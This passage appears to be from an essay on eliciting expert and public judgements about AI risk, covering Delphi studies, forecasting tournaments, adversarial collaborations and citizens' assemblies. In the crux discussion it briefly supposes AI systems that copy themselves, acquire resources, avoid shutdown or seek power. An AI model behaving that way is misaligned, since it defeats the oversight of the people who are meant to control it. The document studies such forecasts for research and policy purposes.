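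People will want to move their pins after talking to each other. The organiser should let them, but should leave the first pins in place and use a second colour for the new positions. If the board shows only the final positions, nobody can tell whether the group agreed from the start or only after talking.

Before taking the board down, the organiser should type every answer into a spreadsheet, since a photograph is a poor record, and publish it with the exact wording of the question, the number of cards and a note of any pins that were not votes. If the wording turns out to be wrong, it is better to add a corrected question than to edit the old one. The 2020 LessWrong page had a question about the doubling of world economic growth, which a reader noticed should have been about the doubling of the economy. Because people had already answered, the page kept the original question and added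 the corrected version beside it.

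## Letting experts argue and revise

Experts who fill in a chart privately give independent answers, but they learn nothing from each other. A specialist in cyberattacks may know of a weakness in power grids that an economist has never heard of, and the economist can't account for it in his estimate until somebody tells him. Discussion can also expose assumptions. Two people whose estimates of the probability of catastrophe differ tenfold may discover that one of them was counting on governments to step in, and they can then discuss whether governments would.

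Discussion can also distort people's answers. A young researcher may move towards a famous professor's number out of deference. Someone at 20% who sees that everybody else is below 5% may drop to 8% without hearing any arguments. After weeks of filling in forms, people may keep an old answer or accept the group's because they want to finish. Deference and conformity both make a group look more united, so an organiser who treats agreement as success will mistake them for learning.

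Exercises on AI have ranged from swapping anonymous comments to eight weeks of calls and written debate between people who flatly disagree.

### A Delphi study of 24 risks

In a Delphi study, experts answer a survey in rounds, see a summary of the group's answers, and may then revise their own. They don't meet or know who wrote which comment, which keeps a professor's fame from influencing junior researchers. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) used this method in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* to ask 272 experts about 24 risks between September and November 2025.

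The risks ranged from toxic content to AI systems that pursue goals of their own. Experts rated only the risks they said they knew about, so the number of raters ran from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency. For each risk, they divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how likely they thought each level was over the next five years. They did this twice, once assuming that organisations and governments add no new safeguards and once assuming that they take practical, cost-effective measures. The experts also rated how vulnerable seven kinds of actor and 14 sectors of the economy were to each risk, and how much responsibility each kind of actor bore for dealing with it.

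That makes 38 numbers for a single risk, and the average expert claimed knowledge of about eight risks. An expert who rated eight risks gave about 300 numbers, in addition to any written comments. In later rounds, the experts saw histograms of the group's ratings and one another's comments, along with AI-written summaries. Saeri and colleagues filled in each form with the expert's earlier answers to save the experts work.

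Saeri and colleagues give no figures for how much the ratings changed between rounds, so it is unclear what effect the discussion had. Pre-filled forms make it easy to leave an answer unchanged. The supplement's feedback examples suggest that experts saw one another's severity ratings only in the third round, which would have left them one chance to revise. Of the 272 experts, 58 did not complete all three rounds. If they held unusual views, their leaving could have made the panel more united without anyone changing their mind.

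Some experts did respond to one another in the comments. After reading two colleagues' remarks on AI that performs worse for some groups of people, one expert asked what the harm was supposed to be measured against, giving the example of a standard estimate of kidney function that is too high for certain patients, who then miss out on transplants. If the alternative were an expensive blood test that their insurance didn't cover, some of them would have missed out anyway. The question didn't specify whether to count all the deaths or only the extra ones, so two experts who agreed on every fact could give different ratings, which an ordinary survey would have recorded as a disagreement about AI.

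### Where the panel agreed

The experts broadly agreed that the companies developing general-purpose AI and the bodies that govern it bear most of the responsibility, and that users and the general public are most vulnerable. Saeri and colleagues counted a rating as a consensus if at least 90% of answers fell within one point of the median on the five-point scale and enough experts chose the median itself. The required share for the median is more than 60% in the paper's methods section but more than 50% in its supplement.

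By their count, the panel reached consensus on 81% of the actor ratings with a median of 5, "extremely vulnerable", and on only 14% of those with a median of 3, "moderately vulnerable". They conclude that experts agree most about who is highly vulnerable. That may be true, but their definition of consensus helps produce the pattern. A median of 5 is possible only if at least half the experts chose 5, so ratings at the top of the scale nearly always meet the 50% threshold. A median of 3 can arise when only a fifth of the experts chose 3 and the rest split evenly above and below it.

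### What the severity ratings mean

These were the five risks with the highest average severity. The second column gives the number of experts who claimed knowledge of the risk, and the last two give the panel's average probability of catastrophic harm within five years.

| Risk | Experts | No new safeguards (95% interval) | Practical safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 120 | 21.5% (16.9–26.4%) | 12% |
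| Competitive dynamics | 68 | 16.6% (12.0–21.6%) | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 84 | 21.0% (15.1–27.5%) | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 80 | 18.0% (12.1–24.8%) | 11% |
| False information | 71 | 12.8% (8.9–18.1%) | Between 5% and 10% |

Experts judged that, without new safeguards, 18 of the 24 risks had a probability of at least 10%. The project's MIT web page, *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, presents this in a headline as the probability the risks "carry" and identifies it as expert judgment only in the text below.

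"Catastrophic" here includes more than a million deaths, a financial loss of $100 billion or a global collapse of democracy. The scale also equates money and lives inconsistently. The "substantial" level goes up to 99 deaths or a loss of $100 million, which is about $1 million per death. The next level, "severe", goes up to a million deaths or $10 billion, which is $10,000 per death. A $100 billion loss is much easier to imagine within five years than a million deaths, and Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that experts may have concentrated on whichever kind of harm was easiest to quantify. The 21% for weapons and cyberattacks could therefore mostly reflect the chance of large financial losses.

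This explains much of the difference from other surveys. LEAP asked its experts only about events that kill more than 800 million people, and their median estimate was a 1% chance of such an event by 2030, even if AI progress is rapid.

The figures are also averages, which a minority can raise substantially. If 90 experts put a risk at 2% and ten put it at 80%, the average is 9.8% but the median is 2%. Saeri and colleagues note that their panellists disagreed sharply about the probability of catastrophe, so the median might be quite different from the average.

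Even with practical safeguards, none of the 24 risks was rated below 5%. That minimum is suspiciously high. One expert wrote that a catastrophe from toxic content alone was unlikely within five years, and it is hard to see how such content could kill a million people or cost $100 billion in that time. As with chips and bins, people who are unsure may well give every risk a few percentage points. The percentage scale may also have inflated the figures, as it seems to have done in the Forecasting Research Institute's experiment with the public.

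Saeri and colleagues argue that a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years would be intolerable under many risk-management frameworks. But those frameworks require an estimate of how often something happens, and the paper's figures summarise belief and are not calibrated frequencies, according to a footnote. The experts also rated only the risks they knew about, which tend to be the ones they worry about. When all 272 chose their top three concerns from the full list, overreliance on AI came eighth, although it had ranked 20th by severity. The most common choice, weapons and cyberattacks, appeared on 26.8% of the lists. Random choices would have put each risk on 12.5% of them, so the experts shared some priorities but were far from agreement.

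The study is more useful for comparing risks with each other, since the same scale applied to all of them, but only where the differences are large. The five average severity scores in the table range from 3.44 to 3.49 out of 5, which is far too close to rank them.

### Writing a path to superintelligence

Delphi panellists exchange numbers and comments but don't have to explain how the outcome would come about. At a 2024 scenario workshop, each participant wrote a five-stage path to superintelligence and then revised it in a group of three.

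Writing down the stages makes people commit to specifics. Someone who believes superintelligence will arrive in 2030 has to say what AI can do in 2028, who controls it and why nobody has stopped it. If she can't fill in a stage, or two stages contradict each other, she has found a weakness in her view before hearing from anyone else.

A group of three can use the stages to find where its members disagree. After each stage, they can ask each other when they would expect superintelligence if events had followed the story up to that point. Suppose the author answers 2032 every time, while a colleague answers 2045 after the first two stages and 2033 after the third, in which AI takes over most of the work of AI research. The two evidently agree about what would follow from automated research but disagree about whether it will happen soon, so they can spend their time on the second question.

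A detailed story can feel more likely than it is. If each of the five stages has a 70% chance of following from the one before, the whole path has about a 17% chance (0.7⁵). A participant who has spent an afternoon on her scenario may treat it as her forecast, and her two colleagues may do the same once they have helped to repair it. Organisers who also want timelines should collect them before the writing starts and again at the end. The first drafts are also worth keeping, because in a group of three, one confident speaker can easily sway the other two.

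### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute designed its 2022 tournament, the XPT, to test whether people with opposing views could change each other's forecasts, as it explains in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*. According to *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines*, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts took part over four months. Only some of the experts specialised in AI, while others worked on dangers such as nuclear war and pandemics.

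The tournament had four stages. Participants first forecast alone. They then forecast in teams of only experts or only superforecasters, which let each group prepare its case before the third stage mixed the two. In the last stage, they forecast again after seeing another team's arguments.

The institute rewarded accurate forecasts and written reasons that made other people's forecasts more accurate. For distant questions, it also asked participants to predict one another's forecasts, much as it later did in LEAP. This gives everyone a reason to study the other side, but it doesn't show who is right, since a person can win by correctly predicting forecasts that turn out to be wrong.

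The institute's report on the tournament gives these final medians for the period to 2100.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Human extinction caused by AI | 0.38% | 3% |
| AI catastrophe (over 10% of people killed) | 2.13% | 12% |
| Human extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% |

In the AI rows, the expert figures come from experts on AI. The figures of 1% and 6% are for extinction from all causes, but articles about the tournament often quote them as the risk from AI. This mistake doubles the experts' estimate of the AI risk and multiplies the superforecasters' by more than two and a half.

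After months of argument, with money at stake, the AI experts' median estimate of the probability of extinction by AI was still about eight times the superforecasters'. The two groups often agreed about what AI would do in the next few years, and they were about equally accurate on the 38 questions that could be checked by mid-2025, according to the institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. So the experts' higher estimate can't simply have come from expecting faster short-term progress.

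The organisers found the result puzzling if participants were patiently weighing clues about the future, but less puzzling if they were looking for evidence that they had been right all along. This is easier to do on distant questions, where no outcome will embarrass them. The organisers noted that the participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts only for the long run, and overestimated how worried others were. This fits their explanation, but also others. For example, someone who thinks AI will be harmless until it becomes very powerful, and lethal afterwards, would also make ordinary forecasts for 2025 and extreme ones for 2100.

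Participants gave a simpler explanation, that the debate was poor. The tournament had 172 questions, counting each date separately, on subjects including AI, renewable energy and bioweapons. One participant recalled that it felt like a drag at points, and that commitment and the reward money helped keep them going. The blogger Scott Alexander argued that many participants had probably never met the arguments about extinction by AI before. He thought a couple of months of discussion amid so many other questions might not be enough for even a clever person to absorb them.

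If Alexander was right, people chosen because they disagree about AI should move closer together after a longer debate on that subject alone. The institute held such a debate the following spring.

### Eleven sceptics and eleven concerned participants

In an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree work together to find out why, and look for evidence that would settle the matter. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes one that the institute ran in April and May 2023. The concerned group was made up of 11 domain experts, suggested by members of the effective altruism movement and staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project. The sceptical group was made up of nine superforecasters and two domain experts.

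For eight weeks the participants read background material, made forecasts, argued online and met on video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this and the median concerned participant 31. The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. Rosenberg and colleagues defined this as human extinction, or a collapse that keeps the world economy below $1 trillion a year, or the population below one million, for at least a million years. An AI takeover that left a large and prosperous human population without power would not count.

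| Group | Median at the start | Median at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Concerned | 25% | 20% |
| Sceptical | 0.10% | 0.12% |

The sceptics barely changed their forecasts. The concerned group's forecast fell by five points, but the arguments may have had little to do with that. Six of its members lowered their forecasts, and three of the six said they did so because politicians and the public were paying more attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4, something they could have learned without taking part.

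Each side understood the other's arguments and could summarise them well, both during the project and in surveys afterwards. That is good evidence against Alexander's explanation, at least for these 22 people. The sceptics spent a median of two working weeks on the subject and, at the end, still put the chance of an AI catastrophe at about one in 800.

### The search for cruxes

Rosenberg and colleagues asked participants to find cruxes, meaning questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers would change people's forecasts for 2100 as much as possible. To measure a crux, they needed three probabilities from each person: that the event would happen, that there would be a catastrophe if it did, and that there would be a catastrophe if it didn't.

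They give the example of a concerned participant who starts at 25%. She gives some event a 20% chance. If it happens she will drop to 6.2%, and if it doesn't she will rise to 29.7%. The three numbers fit together, because

0.2 × 6.2% + 0.8 × 29.7% = 25%.

A consistent set of answers must average out to the starting figure in this way. Someone who expects the evidence to leave her less worried on balance should already be less worried. So the event in the example would greatly relieve the participant, but she thinks she will probably be a little more worried by 2030 than she is now.

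Two people can both expect their disagreement to shrink. In a hypothetical example, a concerned expert puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 20% and a sceptic puts it at 1%, and both are waiting to see whether testers find that AI has a dangerous ability.

| | Concerned expert | Sceptic |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that testers find the ability | 60% | 10% |
| Chance of catastrophe if they do | 25% | 5.5% |
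| Chance of catastrophe if they don't | 12.5% | 0.5% |

The gap between them is now 19 points. It will be 19.5 points if testers find the ability and 12 if they don't. The expert therefore expects an average gap of 0.6 × 19.5 + 0.4 × 12 = 16.5 points, and the sceptic, using his own probabilities, expects 12.75. Neither expects to change their own mind on average, so each expects the gap to narrow because the evidence will move the other closer to their view.

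The best crux in the actual project was of this kind but much weaker. It was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find by 2030 that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. For the median pair of opponents, learning the answer would be expected to narrow their disagreement from 22.7 points to 21.5, a reduction of about 5%.

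The crux shows what kind of evidence could sway each side. The sceptics did not find theoretical arguments persuasive, but they said they would take a demonstration seriously. The concerned participants would be somewhat less worried if AI kept improving for years without gaining such an ability.

Most of the other good cruxes mattered to only one side. The concerned group's best questions were about alignment and progress in alignment research. The sceptics' best questions were about new lethal technologies and AI systems caught seeking power in harmful ways. This helps explain why eight weeks of discussion achieved so little. For example, a sceptic who argues that lethal technology is hard to build is addressing his own main doubt, but the concerned person's view doesn't depend on it.

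Some popular topics turned out to be weak cruxes. AI's near-term effects on the economy and progress in many of its abilities made little difference to either group. Someone watching a debate about whether AI will soon raise economic growth will probably learn little about why the speakers disagree over extinction.

Participants also said they would learn a lot from seeing whether their own peers changed their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues think the most likely reason is that people take a trusted peer's change of mind as a sign of surprising new evidence. Conformity could also explain it, and they leave separating the two to future work. Either way, a sceptic might listen more closely to a former sceptic than to another worried expert.

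### A longer horizon and different worldviews

Despite their different headline figures, both groups thought it very likely that by 2100 AI would outperform human thinking in more than 95% of the areas that matter to the economy. The median sceptic gave this a 90% chance and the median concerned participant 88%. The groups therefore did not disagree much about whether very capable AI would arrive this century. Some sceptics, however, thought that AI would also need strong physical abilities to do severe damage, and that a long tail of tasks would still need humans.

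The two groups' forecasts were closer still when Rosenberg and colleagues asked about the next thousand years and a wider set of bad outcomes: extinction caused by AI, the loss of half the human population, or average well-being falling below four out of ten. The median concerned participant gave a 40% chance that at least one would happen, and the median sceptic 30%. The concerned group put most of its probability before 2100, while the sceptics spread theirs over the whole period. The concerned group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force deciding what happens in the world was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450.

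The medians don't establish that the dispute is mostly about timing, because the question with the longer period also covered a broader list of outcomes, and we can't tell how much each change contributed. A person can think extinction almost impossible and still see a good chance that AI will make people miserable at some point in a thousand years. The institute could have separated the two effects by asking about extinction alone over a thousand years and comparing the answers. A forecast for the year 3000 is also very weak evidence about what will happen then, and many participants stressed that they had no confident predictions about such distant events.

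The two groups based these forecasts on different views of how the world works. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, so humanity is unlikely to end suddenly. The concerned participants began with what happened to other species when a more intelligent one arrived, such as the large mammals that died out on most continents after humans reached them. They were also more willing to trust arguments with several logical steps, while the sceptics doubted that such arguments help much with prediction.

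The two sides disagree about whether AI is like the arrival of a new species, and neither can settle that by citing a fact. Assuming that change will be slow works well for most questions, including most of those on which superforecasters earned their title, but it will fail if the comparison holds.

### What it means when nobody changes their mind

People can reason well from the same evidence and still end up far apart if they start with different prior beliefs. The mathematician Robert Aumann proved that two perfectly rational people must hold equal probabilities if they share the same priors and each knows the other's current probability and knows that the other knows. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* notes that his assumptions, especially the one about identical priors, seldom hold in real disputes. They clearly didn't hold in these discussions,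 since a person who begins with the record of slow change has a different prior from one who begins with the fate of the mammoths. The theorem therefore doesn't show that the discussions went badly wrong.

Small changes in belief are also normal when opponents collaborate. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports a survey of scholars who took part in such projects. About 34% said that beliefs had shifted, 24% said they had not, and 41% gave a more complicated answer, often that both sides now understood better when each theory applied. It would be surprising if people who disagree about what will happen by 2100 changed their views more, since they can't run an experiment together, as those scholars usually could.

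The tournament and the adversarial collaboration failed to produce a shared forecast. After some 1,200 hours of work, if the median participants were typical, one group put the probability of extinction by AI at 0.12% and the other at 20%, and nothing in the eight weeks shows which group to believe.

The collaboration did better at finding out what the dispute is about, mainly by ruling out explanations. Neither misunderstanding of the other side's case nor disagreement about whether AI will become very capable this century explains much of the gap. Rosenberg and colleagues think four other disagreements matter more: how soon AI will far surpass people in every relevant area, how often AI systems will develop goals that could lead to extinction, how hard it would be even for an advanced AI to kill everyone, and how well society will respond. But the best question they found that will have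 an answer by 2030 accounts for only a twentieth of the gap. A peer-reviewed version of the work, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates: Exploring the limits of adversarial collaboration*, was published in 2025.

When experts are deadlocked, an organiser can sort their disagreements by type, since each type calls for a different remedy. *Why They Disagree*, a study of conversations about AI risk on Lex Fridman's podcast, separates disagreements over definitions, facts, causes and morals. If two people mean different things by "catastrophe", the organiser can quickly reword the question. If they disagree about what METR will find, they can wait for the result. A dispute over causes, such as whether capable systems tend to develop dangerous goals, needs research, and more discussion is unlikely to settle it. No forecast will resolve a moral disagreement about how much risk is acceptable.

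In the institute's project, that last kind of disagreement was smaller than the forecasts suggest. Several sceptics objected to the idea that they weren't worried. One called 1% a high risk, and another saw no reason for policy to differ whether the chance of 60% of humanity dying was 1% or 25%. The sceptics' median forecast was far below 1%, though. An organiser who had asked only for probabilities would have reported two camps whose forecasts differed more than a hundredfold, and missed that some members of both wanted governments to act.

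## Deliberating with citizens chosen by lot

Citizens' assemblies and deliberative polls can advise on how much risk from AI is acceptable, a question no forecast can settle. In a deliberative poll, the organiser surveys a representative sample, briefs the participants, lets them question experts and talk in small groups, and then surveys them again. Participants complete the final survey privately, so they do not have to agree on a text as assembly members do.

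### The procedure and its weak points

In November 2025, the AI Center at EPFL, a technical university in Lausanne, held an assembly on AI for French-speaking Switzerland with the University of Geneva. EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) describes the steps in enough detail for readers to see where someone could bias the result.

Whoever writes the question decides much of what members can recommend. A group that is asked how Switzerland can make good use of AI is unlikely to conclude that nobody should build AGI. EPFL asked a broad question and let members choose their priorities. This gave them more control over the agenda but did not require them to discuss catastrophe.

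Switzerland's Federal Statistical Office supplied 7,000 random addresses, balanced by age and sex, and EPFL sent a letter to each. Of the people invited, 734 completed an online questionnaire about AI and 177 (2.5%) offered to attend all four days. EPFL then drew 40 members in a weighted lottery, adjusting each volunteer's chance of selection so that the group would come close to its targets for age, sex, education and political position.

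| | 734 respondents | 177 volunteers | 40 members |
|---|---|---|---|
| University-level education | 44.0% | 49.2% | 37.5% |
| On the right (8–10 on a scale from 0 to 10) | 11.2% | 6.8% | 8.1% |

The volunteers were better educated and less right-wing than the respondents. The lottery partly corrected this, but it could not correct for anything EPFL left out of the targets, such as opinions of AI. The questionnaire had already found that 31% of respondents had a negative view of AI, so an organiser could easily have reserved about 12 of the 40 places for people with that view. The pool would still have been limited to the one person in ten who answered. EPFL suspects that the technical subject put off people who didn't feel familiar with AI.

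The organiser also chooses the experts and the briefing material, and this choice probably gives it more influence than any other step. Marcel Salathé of the EPFL AI Center gave the introductory talk, which covered the history of AI, how it works, open models, Swiss projects, and the data, computing power and energy that AI needs. Two members of the national parliament, one from The Centre and one from the Greens, then discussed regulation, data security and Switzerland's digital independence. Salathé and Olga Baranova of the organisation CH++ spoke on the second day. The listed topics did not include loss of control or mass death.

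One of the assembly's final proposals calls for lasting public funding for AI research and lists EPFL first among its example recipients. Members may well have reached this view on their own, since 57% of the survey's respondents trusted universities to develop AI responsibly and only 10% trusted technology companies. But an organiser that supplies the main expert can't rule out its own influence. Members rated EPFL's neutrality at 9.8 out of 11, which is better evidence that the staff behaved fairly than that the content was balanced, because members can't notice the absence of arguments they have never heard.

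In the small groups, a facilitator can sway the discussion by calling on some people more than others, or by summarising a vague remark in clearer words than the speaker used. EPFL's members agreed on rules for listening and speaking time, and did an exercise on unequal participation. Stanford University runs its deliberative polls on a video platform that uses AI to moderate groups of ten. This removes the facilitator's personal bias, but the software's designers then decide how the discussion runs.

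Drafting gives power to whoever groups the ideas. By the end of the first weekend, the Swiss members had eight clusters of issues. On the third day they merged some, dropped one as a separate theme, and kept five. Merging can reduce a concern to half a sentence in a broader theme, so it can disappear without anyone voting against it. Five groups of about eight people then wrote objectives and proposals for one issue each, so only a small part of the assembly wrote each proposal.

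All 40 members debated the drafts and voted where they had to choose between them. EPFL's report gives no vote counts, so a reader can't tell a unanimous proposal from one that passed by 21 votes to 19. DemNext's *AI governance*, a statement by an organisation that promotes citizens' assemblies, favours seeking common ground shared by a supermajority. In a group of 40, a two-thirds rule would require 27 votes, so 14 members could block a proposal. Such a rule makes the result more convincing as the view of the group, but it also favours mild proposals over bold ones.

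After an assembly ends, its sponsor decides what to do with the recommendations. The usual safeguard is for the sponsor to promise beforehand to answer every recommendation and give reasons for rejecting any. Without that promise, the sponsor can publicise the proposals it already liked and ignore the rest. EPFL calls the Swiss proposals a "working basis" for academic, institutional and political discussion, and its report names no public authority that had promised to reply.

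### What the Swiss members said about serious risk

In the survey before the assembly, 63% of respondents were very or extremely concerned that AI systems might become too powerful or uncontrollable. More people worried about hacking and other malicious uses (81%), being unable to tell real information from fake (77%) and privacy (65%).

Respondents could also choose up to two priorities for Swiss AI policy. Preventing uncontrolled or dangerous AI received 21.3% of all choices, and protecting personal data received 36.4%. According to another part of the report, 68% of respondents chose data protection, which implies an average of nearly 1.9 choices per respondent. About 40% of respondents therefore chose preventing uncontrolled or dangerous AI.

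The assembly's 20 proposals don't mention it. Among other things, members asked for a federal office for AI, a label for human-made work, a tax on providers whose AI causes lasting job losses, and a task force against cybercrime. They came closest in the preamble, where, under the motto "AI, good servant, bad master", they called for limits on AI systems' ability to make decisions on their own. They also said AI may be developing too fast for politics to keep up.

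The members may have preferred problems that Switzerland can deal with alone, or followed the subjects the speakers raised, so it would be wrong to conclude that they considered catastrophe and dismissed it. The report doesn't identify the cluster they dropped on the third day. It also records no question about when AGI might arrive or how likely a disaster is. The closest thing to a forecast was a survey question in which 34% of respondents said AI was rather or very likely to replace or transform their own jobs within five years.

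### Whether deliberation changes opinions of AI

By the end, the Swiss members reported a more favourable view of AI, and the shift was statistically significant. But EPFL had no control group of similar people who answered the same questions without deliberating. News can change opinions of AI within weeks, so without a control group it is easy to mistake a change in general public opinion for an effect of the discussion.

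Suppose that support for a rule rises from 50% to 62% among participants and from 50% to 55% in the control group. The news, or the experience of answering twice, can explain five of the 12 points, and the other seven probably come from the event. Because only the participants were briefed, the control group can't show whether those seven points come from good information or from a slanted briefing. To find out, the organiser would have to give some participants a briefing by a different team.

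Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab, which James Fishkin directs, usually uses control groups. The lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* describes an October 2025 poll with 202 participants from across the United States and 52 from Colorado, and control groups of 273 and 67 respectively. The participants discussed proposals in Colorado's law on AI in consumer matters. The law covers predictive systems that help decide who gets a job, a home or medical treatment, not generative AI such as chatbots, so the poll's subject was only distantly related to AGI.

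The lab's summary of the poll doesn't include how opinions changed, but the sample sizes indicate how large a change the poll could detect. If opinion is about evenly split, the final answers of the national participants and their control group have to differ by roughly nine percentage points for chance to be an unlikely explanation, and those of the Colorado groups by about 18. Comparing each person's answers before and after deliberation makes the test more sensitive, but 52 people are still too few to detect a modest shift in Colorado.

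The following month the lab held a forum on AI agents, systems that plan and act on a user's behalf, with 503 participants from the United States and India. Its partners were Cohere, Meta, Oracle, PayPal, DoorDash and Microsoft, according to Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI*. Non-profit organisations and academics checked the briefing for balance, and some also answered participants' questions. That is a better safeguard than EPFL had. But Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Industry-Wide Deliberative Forum Invites Public to Weigh In* explains that the agenda consisted of questions the industry was already considering. Participants could say how agents should behave, which is a different question from whether companies should build ever more capable ones.

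Participants liked agents for routine, low-risk tasks and were wary of them in medicine and finance. They became more open to these uses if agents had safeguards, such as asking for approval before acting. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* adds that participants consistently wanted to know when they were dealing with an agent. They also preferred agents to ask about their cultural norms rather than guess them from their language or location. Neither summary gives before-and-after percentages, so the size of the shift in openness is unclear.

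Earlier polls give a clearer idea of which way opinions shift. Stanford CDDRL, the centre that houses the lab, summarises one, which had a control group, on using AI to place refugees, run a welfare-to-work programme and decide on parole. Participants became more supportive of these uses after learning about them. In a forum on chatbots that the lab ran with Meta, 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States also ended with more positive views, especially those who had known little about AI. Stanford CDDRL's *Deliberative Democracy and the Ethical Challenges of Generative AI* reports that participants in another forum, in five countries from Turkey to South Africa, used AI tools more afterwards.

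Wherever organisers have reported a change in general attitudes, participants have become more favourable to AI. They may have learned that it is more useful or less mysterious than they thought. But these events were about products and public services, and companies or AI researchers helped to organise several of them. Participants who spent a weekend discussing loss of control of AI might well become more worried, but we can't tell from these polls.

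### Exercises on AI risk

The largest attempt to have the public rank AI's risks came in June 2023. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Participatory AI Risk Prioritization* (2023) describes how this non-profit, with OpenAI's cooperation, recruited 1,000 Americans who matched the population by age, gender, income and region. Participants used an online tool to choose between pairs of endings to a sentence about what they wanted to ensure so that AI would be safe for the public. Each ending's score depended on how often participants chose it. The project's staff wrote 92 of the 136 endings, and participants added the other 44.

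The top statement, from a participant, was that people should fully understand what AI systems are and how they work, because relying on something they don't understand is a huge concern. The staff sorted the statements into 15 categories. "Advanced AI", which included AI taking over or developing survival instincts, came sixth by average score. The top three categories (oversight, understanding and governance) were about how to manage risks. Among the 11 categories that describe a type of harm, advanced AI came third, after misuse and poor or untruthful performance.

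This is weak evidence about how much people fear a takeover. Almost anyone will prefer an ending such as "it is used to help (not hurt) people" to a specific and disputable one, so bland statements do well whatever people worry about. For example, a general call for sufficient regulation came second, while the demand to regulate AI like nuclear weapons came third from last. The staff also removed statements that they thought nobody could act on, including one that humanity should not be "dabbling in AI AT ALL", so a participant who wanted to stop AI altogether couldn't vote for that.

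It was also closer to a survey than to an assembly. Participants voted alone, without expert hearings, and only six of them, all volunteers, joined a discussion with OpenAI. One woman compared her dependence on ChatGPT to the way people rely on satellite navigation instead of remembering routes. Another participant feared that AI would come to make every decision better than people do and that they would lose control of their lives, though he thought this might be an improvement. A probability estimate would not capture his concern, since he found this future both likely and hard to judge.

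In Britain, the People's Panel on AI put a global governing body for AI first among its recommendations, according to a presentation by Davies (2024) of Connected by Data, which works on public involvement in decisions about data. Other British exercises have covered narrower topics. For *AI Skills for Life and Work*, Seaman, Bellamy and Radukic (2026) consulted people about skills and jobs. ai@cam's *A future vision for AI* reports on 40 people who discussed public services.

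According to the organisers, none of the main exercises asked citizens when AGI would arrive or how likely a catastrophe was. The table shows how close each came to doing so.

| Exercise | Participants | Closest question to AGI or catastrophe | Date or probability? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collective Intelligence Project and OpenAI, June 2023 | 1,000 | Ten statements on advanced AI, ranked against others | No |
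| Stanford and Meta, on chatbots | 1,545 | None; nearest was whether chatbots should seem human | No |
| Stanford, on Colorado's law, October 2025 | 254 | None | No |
| Swiss assembly, November 2025 | 40, after a survey of 734 | Concern about uncontrollable AI, in the survey | No |
| Stanford, on AI agents, November 2025 | 503 | How far to trust agents with high-risk tasks | No |

The web page *Should we build ASI* comes closer to the central question. Visitors vote on whether to build artificial superintelligence, given a 90% chance of utopia and a 10% chance that everyone dies. This at least separates estimating the risk from judging whether to take it. But anyone can vote without discussing the question, and the two outcomes leave out most of the futures people disagree about. Visitors can't choose, for example, to wait ten years and build it more safely.

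### Values for citizens, estimates for forecasters

It may have been sensible not to ask citizens for a date. Xiyue (2026), in *What an AI Citizens' Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide*, argues that assemblies are well suited to saying what a society values and how much risk it will bear, and to reviewing later whether institutions acted legitimately. They are badly suited to diagnosing a technical incident, which takes specialist knowledge, speed and sometimes information that is dangerous to share. But an assembly can set limits in advance on what officials may do in an emergency.

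The same reasoning applies to forecasts. Superforecasters and AI experts argued for months in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, and their estimates of the chance that AI causes human extinction still differed by a factor of eight. Citizens who deliberate for four days would probably adopt the figure of whichever expert they found most convincing, so an assembly's estimate of, say, 7% would depend more on which experts spoke than on the actual risk.

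Even if citizens make the value judgement, the official who chooses the forecasters can determine the decision. Suppose an assembly decides that companies must stop development if the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 is above 1%. In the tournament, the median AI expert gave 3% and the median superforecaster 0.38%. The assembly's rule would stop development if officials consulted the AI experts and allow it if they consulted the superforecasters.

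Somebody also has to choose which outcomes to estimate. LEAP's definition of catastrophe counts only deaths, so even an accurate estimate based on it is no use to citizens if they care most about keeping control of their own future. The Delphi study of 24 risks placed a loss of $100 billion in the same category as a million deaths, and many citizens would surely reject that equivalence.

At present, AI companies make many of these choices themselves. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to give independent evaluators access to their systems. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, Landemore (2026), writing with Audrey Tang, points out that the companies would hire these evaluators and define the risk thresholds, which can't reassure a rival company or government. Landemore and Tang propose an assembly that represents humanity's diversity and is independent of companies and governments.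 Lazar and Pascal raise the prior question of whether democracies should allow the pursuit of AGI at all.

These objections are right about who should set up the estimates, but citizens are still no better at producing them. An assembly could begin by listing the outcomes its members most want to avoid. Forecasters from several camps would then estimate those outcomes, and members would see the full range of answers and the reasons they differ. *Global Citizen Deliberation on Artificial Intelligence* (Davies, 2024) includes a suitable model, in which citizens review international AI summits and scientific reports.

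Members would then need a rule for what to do when forecasters disagree, as well as a threshold. For example, they could say that governments must act if at least a quarter of AI experts put the chance of extinction by 2100 above 5%. In the tournament, the AI experts' upper quartile was 12%, so this rule would have required action, whereas applying the same threshold to their median of 3% would not. The members should choose between these rules because the choice depends on how cautious they want governments to be.

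Thresholds for acceptable risk may also depend on the answer format, as the public's estimates of extinction risk did. Citizens who write "1%" as the highest risk they would accept might write "1 in a million" on a form that uses odds. An assembly, unlike most surveys, has time to show members both versions and let them discuss the difference.

### Cost, speed and influence

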